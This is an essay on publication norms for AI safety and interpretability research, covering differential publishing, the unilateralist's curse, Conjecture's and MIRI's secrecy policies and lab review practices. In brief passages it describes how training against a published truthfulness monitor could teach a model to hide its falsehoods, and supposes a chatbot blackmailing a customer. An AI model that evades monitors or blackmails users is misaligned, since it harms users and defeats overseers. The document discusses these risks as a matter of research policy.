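In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) proposed "differential publishing". Work with high potential to advance capabilities would go first to a small number of trusted people and organisations, while work with low potential would go straight to a wide audience.

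They worried about interpretability because people who understand a system better can usually improve it more easily. A finding might directly suggest a more capable design, give capabilities researchers an idea to pursue, or provide a tool that speeds up their experiments. In 2023 they knew of only two capability papers motivated by interpretability work. But they expected better interpretability tools to help alignment and capabilities about equally, so the small number of papers might only mean that the tools weren't yet much use for either.

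They list four audiences, in order of increasing effort and readership:

1. A small circle receives a private document or preprint. The author expects these people to benefit from it and trusts them to keep it confidential. The circle usually leaves out newcomers to the field.
2. Readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum see a public post. These two sites probably have the highest share of readers who care about alignment of any public venue.
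3. Academics see a paper on arXiv, the main site for AI preprints. Most of them don't count blog posts as research, however good the posts are.
4. A top conference brings a wider and more varied readership, as well as prestige.

A post can also skip steps. Neel Nanda's work on grokking (in which a network suddenly learns to generalise long after it has memorised its training data) circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore give viral threads no fixed place on the ladder. Suppose a typical forum post reaches 500 capabilities researchers, but one in twenty goes viral and reaches 50,000. The average reach is then about 3,000, six times the typical figure. An author who would be unhappy to see her result at a conference shouldn't post it on a forum in the hope that few people notice.

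Hobbhahn and Chan advise researchers to be cautious by default, because nobody can unpublish an insight. They also suggest asking how many people need to see a result. They think most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics, and that a wider audience mainly helps the field grow or the author get cited.

They would be most careful with foundational insights, which can change how people design or train networks. Methods for detecting something inside a network seem less risky, and more examples of a known kind of finding carry very little risk. Anyone who is unsure should ask someone more senior. Beginners without a mentor shouldn't worry much, because a first project is very unlikely to do great harm.

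Apollo Research, a safety organisation that Hobbhahn leads, now practises differential publishing with a stricter default. Every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, and anyone who wants to lower it has to justify the change.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes four levels of release, based more on what researchers release than on where they publish it. They can make everything public, remove the details relevant to capabilities, share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, or announce a result now and release it later. A review committee must approve each restriction and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal has no such requirement, so a document could stay private simply because everyone has forgotten about it. Navaie also wants researchers to announce publicly that they are withholding something.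 This works well for a safety test but less well for a capability insight, because the announcement itself gives others a clue.

### What five harmless releases prove

Most findings lead to no major advance, but a few have enormous effects. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They conclude that a few publishing decisions account for most of the impact, and that someone who has published five minor results without causing harm shouldn't expect a major one to go equally well.

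Suppose 99 out of 100 findings each bring dangerous AI 0.01 months closer, and the other brings it 3 months closer. That one finding accounts for three-quarters of the total effect. A researcher who publishes five of the hundred at random has a 95% chance of missing it. If she does, she will estimate the average effect at 0.01 months, about a quarter of the true average.

Five releases are also too few to estimate well how often harm occurs. Even if 45% of releases did serious harm, there would be a 5% chance that none of the five did. Any such estimate also assumes that the sixth result resembles the first five. If they were minor and the sixth is a new theory of how networks store information, she can infer almost nothing about it from the earlier releases.

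The safety benefits are just as uneven, which Hobbhahn and Chan admit makes the argument hard to evaluate. A breakthrough in understanding superposition, the way networks pack many concepts into the same components, could help researchers follow what a language model is computing, but it could also make transformers ten times cheaper to run. A rule against publishing anything major would therefore suppress most of the safety benefit too. Larger findings warrant more careful review before release, and minor ones can go out with little more than a quick check.

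### One finding on the ladder

Suppose the researcher with the steering method studies her model's internals to learn why steering works. The model has about 1,000 attention heads, which are components that pass information from one word to another. She finds that 12 heads track whether a statement is true and that 200 others are redundant. Safety researchers could monitor the 12 heads to detect when the model outputs a statement it represents as false, and developers could leave out the 200 to build a model that takes less compute to run.

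She sends the full finding, including a list of all the heads, to five people she trusts. She asks them whether it holds up and how they would use it if they only wanted a more capable model. One of them removes the redundant heads from a larger model and measures the effect. The danger at this step is that a recipient might forward the document or use the idea at work. If the larger model runs on 20% less compute with no loss of accuracy, she doesn't release the finding any further. Suppose instead that it saves 3%, no more than existing methods of shrinking models.

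The five readers should also consider what the finding could lead to. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, recommends assessing the family of methods that may grow out of a paper as well as the paper itself. When OpenAI held back part of GPT-2 in 2019, some people objected that the model's text was too hard to control for it to be useful for disinformation, but other researchers soon began to solve that problem. Similarly, the measured saving of 3% should not reassure the readers much if a better map of the redundant heads would plausibly save 20%.

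If they don't expect this, she writes a forum post about the 12 heads and the monitor, and leaves out the 200. Anyone can now read about the monitor, so a developer could train a model until the monitor stops raising alarms, which might only teach the model to represent its falsehoods elsewhere. Hobbhahn and Chan call this leaking the alignment test set, and recommend keeping some tests in reserve.

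A company could also use the 12 heads to shape training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says it uses its tools to work out what a model would learn from a piece of data and then change what it learns. If her readers expect either use to do more harm than good, she can describe the general approach without saying which heads they are. If the problem appears after she has posted the result, she can only withhold further detail.

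Other scientists have to be able to check her claims in an arXiv paper. To show that only 12 heads track truth, she needs to publish results for every head, including the redundant ones she had left out. Engineers at large companies are the people best able to exploit those results. She should first repeat the pruning test on a newer model, and leave the work on the forum if pruning saves more there than it did on the old one.

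Presenting the paper at a conference reveals few new details, but it brings in many more readers, including capabilities researchers who would never have searched for it. If others are already using the result to make models cheaper, the researcher can still decide not to submit or promote the paper, but that would only slow the spread. Most of the checking therefore has to happen while only five people have the document.

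### Why a capability insight can't be patched

Staged circulation resembles a long-standing practice in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first, allows time for a patch, and then publishes. In 2018, the Axios news article *Computer science's public safety question* reported that several experts suggested other computer scientists could copy this "responsible disclosure", for example by holding back a harmful result until a countermeasure was ready.

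In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the weights of its larger GPT-2 models and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre about an article in TIME, describes leading companies increasingly restricting access to their most capable models. But a researcher who shares an idea can't take it back, while a company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer who misuses it.

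Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosing a flaw often makes software safer. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch fixes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves, so publication helps them little.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe expect many defences against AI misuse to be similarly difficult. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

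The analogy with disclosing software flaws fits capability insights even less well. Warning a software company first makes sense because the company wants to repair its program. If an insight makes training cheaper, AI companies have nothing to repair and a strong incentive to use it, so early notice would give them a head start. Delaying publication can still help if people use the time for safety work, but there is no patch to indicate when publishing has become safe.

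The analogy is also a poor guide to what to withhold. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Code mainly helps less capable users, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model. The scientific idea matters most to highly capable groups that hadn't thought of it. Withholding code can hinder an amateur fraudster, but a company with excellent engineers can write its own. To keep a capability insight from such a company, a researcher has to withhold the idea.

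Withholding code may now offer less protection against amateurs too. If an AI agent can turn a paper's description of a method into a working program, many more people will be able to use that method. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, says that the balance between offence and defence is unsettled for such systems and that no public benchmark measures it.

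Paul Scharre, a security researcher, gave Axios a test that applies more directly to capability insights. He saw a case for suppressing a harmful finding if it was hard to discover but easy to reproduce. The list of redundant heads might qualify, since compiling it could take months and deleting the heads could take an afternoon.

### A network that shares internally

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish a result should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. Researchers should not consider whether someone else is about to publish the same result, though many would use this to judge whether it was hard to discover. If ten groups have the same insight and each expects another to publish, all ten may publish, even if all of them would have preferred secrecy. But a group that stays silent alone achieves little, so the argument is mainly a reason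 for groups to coordinate.

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, suggested a network of people from different organisations who would share their understanding of AI systems freely with each other and commit not to use it to advance capabilities. Members would agree on the audience in advance, whereas on Hobbhahn and Chan's ladder an author picks one for each result. This would let members discuss half-finished ideas without negotiating each time.

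Soares supported interpretability research and thought more people should do it. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that making its research private would hinder its growth. But he expected that if the field became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would find serious capability improvements first, so researchers would have to start working in private before they found them. He considered it much more important to keep outright capabilities research private than interpretability research.

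Nobody knows when someone will make a dangerous discovery, and if the trusted network forms only afterwards, the discoverer will have nobody to tell safely. One reader of Soares's post wanted people to start trying out confidentiality agreements and lists of trusted organisations immediately, although these measures would make research less efficient.

A large network would also struggle to keep secrets. If each member has an independent 2% chance of leaking a given result, the chance of a leak is about 10% in a circle of 5 and 64% in a network of 50. The network could still delay the spread of an insight, but members should probably tell fewer people about the most dangerous insights.

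A commitment to avoid capabilities work may be harder to obtain than secrecy. A reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's post pointed out that Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability research, had not made one. A network without the big AI companies would miss much of the expertise, but including them would mean relying on their staff not to use what they learned from it in their jobs.

The companies do have reasons to cooperate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that competing labs could reduce risk more by coordinating on safety than by making incremental improvements separately. Research cooperation tends to help most when partners contribute complementary skills, so a joint project on a specific safety problem is more realistic than a promise never to profit from a shared insight.

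### What restricted circulation costs

Hobbhahn and Chan expect alignment to need many people who build on and combine each other's work. Groups that can't see each other's results will repeat experiments, including failed ones. Authors also take more care over work they intend to publish, and outside readers may notice mistakes that a few like-minded colleagues miss.

Open publication doesn't guarantee outside checks. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. This was a small pilot that he coded alone, and it would have missed informal feedback. Still, it suggests that keeping a result private reduces formal checking less than one might think.

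Newcomers probably lose the most when results stay within a private circle. They are usually outside it, so they can't learn from its documents, and publishing is the most obvious way for them to get noticed by an organisation. Academics also need publications for their careers. A field that works in private will therefore find it harder to recruit the people it needs, including some who would later have become trusted members.

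Keeping interpretability work private can also slow the improvement of tools, according to 1a3orn, a reader who commented on Soares's post. 1a3orn thought that interpretability was partly about building tools, which get better through use. PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, improved because thousands of people complained about it, corrected its documentation and rewrote parts of it. An interpretability package with twenty users would get very little of this help. Less would be lost if a single big insight will solve interpretability, since a small group might find it in private.

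1a3orn accepted that widely used tools would probably advance capabilities, but would still prefer a world in which capabilities were six months further ahead after five years and everyone could easily look inside their models. For this trade to improve safety overall, the tools would have to save more than six months of safety work over those five years, a speedup of more than 10%. This is plausible if most safety researchers rely on them. A reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's post raised a different concern, that people could build AGI from components they understood and still not understand the AGI.

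A rough calculation shows when delay is worth these drawbacks. Suppose that publishing a finding would speed up the relevant safety work by 4% and capabilities research by 5%. A 12-month delay then loses 12 × 4%, or 0.48 months of safety work, minus whatever the private circle can achieve with the finding in the meantime. It also prevents 12 × 5%, or 0.6 months of capabilities progress. The table shows the overall effect on the margin, where a positive number means that delay helps.

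| Speed-up of capabilities research | The circle gets half of the safety benefit | The circle gets a tenth of the safety benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.36 months | +0.17 months |
| 1% | −0.12 months | −0.31 months |

The first column of results is more realistic if, as Hobbhahn and Chan believe, a small community produces most of the direct benefit. 1a3orn's argument supports the second column. Each view is probably right about a different kind of work. Five experts may get most of the value from a theoretical insight, whereas a software tool needs many users. If the result speeds up capabilities research by 1%, publishing immediately is better in both cases.

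### Sharing with a rival

Hobbhahn and Chan choose readers they trust, but some safety work is useful only if people who distrust each other share it. Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of safety research geopolitical rivals such as the United States and China could work on together. They considered whether cooperation might advance capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance for sabotage.

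| Area of research | Main reason it may be safe to share | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computation a training run used | It checks claims that people have already made | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, or a partner may build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols and best practices | They mostly write down what all sides know | States may push for standards that favour their own companies |
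| Infrastructure, such as software and shared computers | Much of it already exists elsewhere | People can use it for capabilities research or tamper with it |
| Evaluation of AI systems | It measures a system without improving it | It may reveal how to get better performance from a model, or give developers a target |

They judged verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but didn't rule out cooperation on the last two. They based this on the nature of each area and didn't measure how much capability any shared project had passed on.

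Governments have shared information with rivals while limiting what those rivals learn. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

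AI evaluations are harder to limit in this way because testers often need to find out the most a model can do. They can do this with chain-of-thought prompting, which developers can use just as well to improve a product. Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider techniques for drawing out a model's full ability particularly sensitive. They see less risk in sharing tests of how readily a model produces false or biased content. By that standard, the researcher could share her truthfulness questions with a rival, but she should treat the steering method that raises exam scores as a capability technique.

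## Secrecy rules and trusted reviewers inside organisations

Most researchers work in organisations, where their colleagues hear about a result before outsiders do and could pass it on. A few AI organisations have therefore made rules about who may know of a project and who decides whether to publish it.

### Conjecture's policy

The most detailed public example of an organisation's secrecy rules is Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). A forum version, Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, adds the reasoning behind the rules. Conjecture is a for-profit alignment company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2021. He had earlier helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that worked in the open and found it hard to contain risky findings.

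The policy covers only information that could directly advance AGI capabilities, not information that would merely embarrass the company. Staff should presume that five things are infohazards:

1. code that trains neural networks faster;
2. a new technique for training them faster;
3. a specific new theory that leads to such techniques;
4. the fact that Conjecture has used an already published technique to train networks faster;
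5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one.

Conjecture's reason for keeping quiet about a technique that anyone can look up is that its interest would draw attention to the technique. Many papers claim to offer ways to speed up training, and an outsider who learns which method a serious team has adopted can skip the rest.

Everything on the list concerns the speed of training, so the list doesn't cover the method for steering a finished model towards the truth. But that method would fall under a broader rule that staff should start any technical or conceptual project as secret if it could conceivably lead to capabilities progress. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the default is to agree.

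Conjecture assigns a level of disclosure to whole projects where it can, because people find it easier to keep track of a few large secrets than many small ones:

- Secret information is for named individuals, who can include outsiders.
- Private information is for looser groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at one other safety organisation.
- Public information is for anyone. Forum posts count as public, and Conjecture assumes that nobody can take them back.

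Every secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. On a secret project, everyone who knows the secret must agree to the sharing of each of these facts. Staff keep the document where only project members can open it and, where possible, discuss secrets aloud instead of in writing.

Leahy, the chief executive, was the infohazard coordinator and had access to every project. He also had a designated line of successors. He helped set each project's secrecy level and settled unclear cases. If a member of a secret project wanted to let someone else in, the other members could object, and Leahy made the final decision. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, would lose their job. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect.

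Suppose the researcher with the steering method worked at Conjecture with two colleagues. Because steering raised the model's exam score, the project would start as secret, and the access document would list the three of them and Leahy. All four might agree to let other colleagues know that the team works on honesty in language models, but they couldn't mention the exam. If an outsider described a similar idea to the researcher, she could listen but not discuss it, even if they might never meet again. She couldn't tell her partner either, because then everyone on the project would have to trust everyone else's partner.

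To move a project from secret to private at Conjecture, all its members and the coordinator must agree. To make private information public, all the members must agree, and so must a "strong majority" of the trusted people they consult outside the company. Conjecture didn't say what share counts as a strong majority.

In the forum version of the policy, Conjecture named the well-known alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as possible reviewers. It was still contacting people and planned to list them once they confirmed, but the version on its own website names nobody. The policy is evidence that Conjecture intended to have such a panel, but not that the panel ever reviewed a paper.

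It is also unclear how long Conjecture applied the policy. Critics pointed out that the company's leaders could change the rules whenever they liked, and that Leahy had already moved from open-source AI to strict secrecy with little public explanation. *The Man Who Built AI Says It Could Kill Us All*, a newsletter article by gcoleman86, reports that Leahy left in March 2026 to become American director of ControlAI, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. If so, the coordinator named in the policy has gone, and it is not publicly clear whether a successor still applies it.

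### The chance of a leak

Conjecture uses simple arithmetic to justify limiting who knows a secret. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, and one person's lapse doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all 30 keep them is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The table adds the same calculation for a group of five.

| Chance that one person keeps all the secrets | Chance that all 30 people do | Chance that all 5 people do |
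|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% |

Dividing the staff into small groups means each leak gives away less, because someone who knows about only one project can't reveal the others. It doesn't by itself make leaks rarer across the company. If the 30 people work on six secret projects in groups of five, and each person has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that nothing leaks from any project is still 21%.

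Nobody has measured how likely one person is to leak a secret, and the likelihood probably varies a lot. Conjecture notes that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, and that people who feel stressed or isolated are more likely to talk. It therefore considered giving everyone some work they could discuss, and giving each secret project a confidant who would know the outline but not the technical details. Conjecture's policy is meant to prevent accidents and indiscretions, and it leaves protection against spies to other rules.

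### The unilateralist's curse

A result can also get out because one well-meaning person believes it should. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this will happen too often when several people can each act alone.

Suppose ten people know about a result that would do more harm than good if released. Each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that someone releases it. This is true even if nobody is selfish or biased towards release. The person with the most favourable view determines the outcome, and the highest of ten estimates of the value of release is usually too high.

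In the general model, releasing a result has a true value *V*, and each of *N* people estimates it with a random error. If *V* is negative, someone wrongly favours release when her error is large enough to make her estimate positive. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is no larger than *x*. Then

chance that one person wrongly favours release: *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

chance that at least one of them does: *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

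If errors follow a bell curve and the harm equals one standard deviation, *p* is about 16%. That makes *P* about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues give a possible example from physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, although he correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out he feared a German bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and this led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. He may still have been right to speak, but a decision with large consequences depended heavily on one man's guess about Germany's progress.

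Ideally, everyone who could release a result would discuss it first, but discussing an infohazard can spread it, and a researcher may not know who else has the information. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest a test she can apply alone. Her decision to publish only makes a difference if everyone else has decided against it, so she should ask whether publishing would still seem right if her estimate of its value were the highest in the group.

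The more people who are able to release a result, the more cautious each of them should be. In a model where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, someone who is the only person able to release the result should do so if her estimate of its value is above 0. With two such people, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. A researcher can't put her own estimate on this scale, but she can use the model to decide which way to adjust. If she thinks that several other groups have the same insight and all of them have kept it quiet, she should be more reluctant to publish.

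This conflicts with the argument from rediscovery, according to which publishing does less harm when other groups have the same insight. Which argument applies depends on why the other groups haven't published. If they are still writing their papers, she does little extra harm by publishing first. If they finished a year ago and decided not to publish, they may have had a reason she doesn't know about.

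### What unanimity costs

An organisation can stop individuals from releasing results on their own by requiring everyone's consent, but this creates the opposite error of withholding results that should be released. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block something, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. The most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome.

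The table shows both errors for the group of ten, assuming each person has a 10% chance of misjudging any result, harmful or beneficial.

| Rule for releasing a result | Chance of releasing a harmful one | Chance of holding back a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can release it | 65% | below 0.01% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| At least eight must agree | below 0.01% | 7% |
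| All ten must agree | below 0.01% | 65% |

A simple majority does very well, as Bostrom and colleagues also found in their own model. Requiring eight votes makes sense if releasing a harmful result is far worse than withholding a beneficial one. It may be, because an organisation can reverse a decision to withhold but not a decision to disclose, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues observe in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. Requiring ten votes instead of eight gains almost nothing, though, and makes a beneficial result about nine times as likely to stay hidden.

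To publish a result, Conjecture required unanimous approval from project members and a strong majority of outsiders. With the same 10% error rate, a five-person team alone would block 41% of the results it ought to publish. Also requiring four votes from five outside reviewers would raise the figure only to 46%, so most of the blocking would come from inside the team. In practice, the figure would probably be lower, because team members would talk to each other and some would change their minds.

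One reader of the Conjecture post pointed out that the more people in the company know a secret, the harder it becomes to let the rest of the company know it. Another disliked decisions by consensus and suggested that one person make each decision, which a certain number of colleagues could overrule. This reader also expected outside reviewers to take months over what should take days, and suggested asking them to promise an answer within a month. Because the coordinator could also be a bottleneck, the reader proposed that he answer requests to share a private project the same day and requests to add someone to a secret one within two days.

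All the percentages in the table hold only if reviewers make errors independently. If 5% of results carry a danger that only people with experience of the largest models would recognise, and none of the ten reviewers has that experience, all ten will approve those results and no voting rule will help. Three reviewers with different backgrounds might then be safer than ten who think alike.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the historical objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have voted down. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to it presumably thought he shouldn't. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the paper's concession on this point to argue against its conclusion.

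Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the unilateralist's curse may have been a useful counterweight. Similarly, if a researcher in a secretive organisation already needs the consent of her whole team, a coordinator and a panel of outsiders to publish, the rules are biased against release, and she shouldn't lean further against it to correct for the curse. A researcher who can publish without anyone's consent should make that correction.

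### Secrecy as a way to think freely

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a simpler rule in 2018, four years before Conjecture. It would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, explained the decision in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018).

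MIRI was trying to clarify the basic concepts of alignment, and Soares thought it very hard to predict whether such work would help capabilities. It might turn out like interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. This keeps rounding errors within known limits but doesn't make any calculation faster, and an insight like that ought to spread as widely as possible. Or it might be like probability theory, which alone can't identify a picture of a cat but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Since it can take years to find out where an idea leads, he favoured delaying release, possibly for a very long time.

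He also argued that secrecy helped MIRI's own researchers. They knew that their ideas might be dangerous, and he reported that many of them flinched from having an idea if they hadn't already thought through its effect on capabilities. In closed retreats, where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private, they found that they could think more freely. The rule let them tell colleagues about an idea first and assess its risks only before making it public. These were the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI had an interest in believing them, but the mechanism is plausible.

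Conjecture's rules lose much of this benefit. A researcher there must consider what she may tell her colleagues, so she has to make the check that MIRI wanted to postpone immediately. But fewer people can leak each secret. An organisation that mainly worries about leaks should probably follow Conjecture, while one that depends on half-formed ideas has more reason to let all its staff talk to each other.

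Soares expected substantial drawbacks, since MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism. He was less worried about depriving other researchers of insights, because few of them used MIRI's published theories. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, who thought the step was useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences.

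The consequences are hard to interpret. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares thought by December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A MIRI employee, speaking personally, later said that a large project of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Outside readers might have spotted a dead end sooner, but MIRI had chosen an exceptionally difficult problem and might have failed just as badly if it had worked in public.

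MIRI has since moved most of its effort to policy and communications. A member of its communications team wrote in 2024 that MIRI still did some alignment research, though much less than before. If the 2018 rule is still in force, it now applies to far less work.

### Publication reviews at the large companies

The large AI companies have many more safety researchers than Conjecture or MIRI, and they have published much less about how they decide what to release.

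Anthropic says it decides case by case and doesn't treat any area of research as always safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. This resembles the margin calculation, which also compares safety and capability effects. Anthropic hasn't made public who sits on the review or how often it blocks a paper. Wasil and colleagues add that in 2023 the company said it rarely published capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field.

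The 2025 forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* reports conversations with two Anthropic researchers. In late 2023, one described a policy of publishing safety research even if it hurt the company commercially, though not everything was published. The other said more recently that researchers were generally very free to publish, but that teams considered whether a paper was worth the effort.

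Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules, according to an April 2025 Financial Times article that the same post summarises. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and authors had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors, or that made its Gemini models look worse or less safe than rival models. These reasons are commercial, and a paper that shows a weakness in Gemini could be very useful for safety without helping anyone make a model more capable.

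Current and former OpenAI employees have disagreed about how much of its safety work the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of this work was unpublished and that OpenAI should do more to release it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the work relevant to existential risk was published, but warned that he might meet less resistance than his colleagues. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. French-Owen and Gao may both be right, because French-Owen was describing mostly practical work on problems such as abuse and self-harm.

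These accounts date from 2023 to 2025, and most come from people describing their own experience. Any of the three companies may have changed its rules since then.

### Choosing the reviewers

Companies have their own reasons to publish or withhold results, so who makes the decision matters. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards, with members from their safety and security teams, and have authors complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing. They also want findings a company withholds to go into a private repository with a time stamp. The time stamp could later prove that a researcher had a result first, so she would have less reason to rush to publish.

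People on an internal board understand the company's models and can meet within a week. But they depend on the company for their salaries and often own shares in it, so they gain from withholding a result that would help a competitor, whatever its effect on safety, and from publishing one that would attract investors or new staff. Conjecture's coordinator had a similar conflict, because he ran a company that had raised $10 million from venture capitalists.

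Outside reviewers don't share that conflict, but they may have others. A reviewer who works for a rival learns a commercial secret by reading the paper, and one who builds on the author's work wants it published. Reviewers will also probably get more blame for approving a paper that proves dangerous than for stopping one that would have done good, because few people ever learn what a withheld paper could have achieved. An anxious reviewer might therefore wrongly approve 2% of harmful results but wrongly reject 30% of beneficial ones. If five such reviewers judged independently and four had to approve, the panel would hold back 47% of the beneficial results.

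How an organisation picks its panel can matter as much as the voting rule. The four candidates in Conjecture's post had all commented on the draft policy and were prominent in the same alignment community. This makes them well informed about risks from advanced AI and easier to trust with a secret, but also more likely to overlook the same things. A panel for the steering method would ideally include someone who has trained large commercial models and knows what a few extra points on an exam are worth to a company, although that person would also be among those best placed to exploit the method.

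Bostrom and colleagues note that if only those able to carry out a project can vote on it, the vote may leave out people who could have acquired the ability but thought the project a bad idea. A panel of people who build frontier AI models, for example, would leave out researchers who refused to build them. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the option of including everyone the decision will affect, but this is impossible for a secret result, so at best a reviewer can represent those people's interests.

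Every outside reviewer is one more person who can leak. If each of five reviewers has a 5% chance of leaking, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. This risk matters mainly for papers the panel rejects, since the approved ones will soon be public, and a reviewer who serves for years will see more and more rejected papers. An organisation can limit the risk by rotating reviewers, or by first showing them only a description of the capability gain and sharing the method if they can't decide without it.

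### Commercial secrecy and caution

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important safety work to gain an advantage. A company might want business customers to see it as the only safe supplier. It might expect stricter laws and hope to comply before its competitors can. It might withhold a safety technique that it considers too expensive to use, so that nobody asks why it isn't using it. Or it may not want to publicise a problem that it can't solve. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that publishing a problem without a solution had become much harder.

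The post's author is confident that companies keep some safety research internal but is much less sure why. Most of it may go unpublished for mundane reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks, many useful improvements are too small or too specific to one company's systems to interest anyone else, and teams are busy with the next release. Some results, such as a working method for getting round a model's safeguards, are also risky to publish for reasons unrelated to capabilities.

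Better evidence comes from self-driving cars. The post describes a study by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), who interviewed people in that industry about why companies don't share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one called the data "the new gold". Car companies may have more reason to withhold data than AI companies, because they must show that a vehicle is safe before putting it on the road, whereas AI companies face no such test for most of their products.

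Some people think AI companies instead have an incentive to share safety research. They argue that if one company's chatbot blackmails a customer, the customer may give up on AI rather than switch to a rival, since rare failures are hard to compare between products. Every company would then benefit from making the others safer. A critic replied that much safety research improves how well a model judges which requests to refuse, which customers can easily compare. Both could be true of different work, in which case a company would share research on rare failures and keep its research on refusals secret. Another reader of the post doubted that customers would pay a supplier to reduce the risk of human extinction, because each customer bears only a tiny share of that risk.

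Companies can do harm by withholding safety work. Competitors release models that they could have made safer with that work, and outside researchers have to guess which topics the companies have already covered. These researchers may avoid an important topic because they wrongly assume the companies are working on it.

The hardest cases are results that do advance capabilities, because a company then has both commercial and safety reasons to withhold them. One reader of the post said that scalable oversight is a large part of company safety research, and that it is useful enough for capabilities that companies probably won't want to publish it by default. An outsider who sees only that a paper hasn't appeared can't tell which reason was decisive.

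How a company uses a result it withholds helps show why it is withholding it. A six-month embargo on an insight that speeds up capabilities research works best if nobody uses the insight in the meantime. If the field's leading company found the insight and uses it during those six months, dangerous AI may arrive just as early as if the company had published, and the embargo will mainly have kept its competitors behind. A company that cited capability risk as its reason for secrecy but built the result into its next model would be protecting its lead.

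Wasil and colleagues give a reason for protecting a lead. If few companies are close to the frontier, each feels less pressure to cut corners, and a careful leader can spend more time on safety. They acknowledge that this works only if the leaders are relatively responsible. The argument suits any leading company, so someone outside the company should assess it.

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that auditors could see all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement and certify that the company shares enough of the important work. They could also check whether the company's reasons for withholding a paper are consistent with how it used the paper. The post also discusses a legal duty to publish safety research, but says companies might respond by relabelling it as capabilities research or doing less of it.

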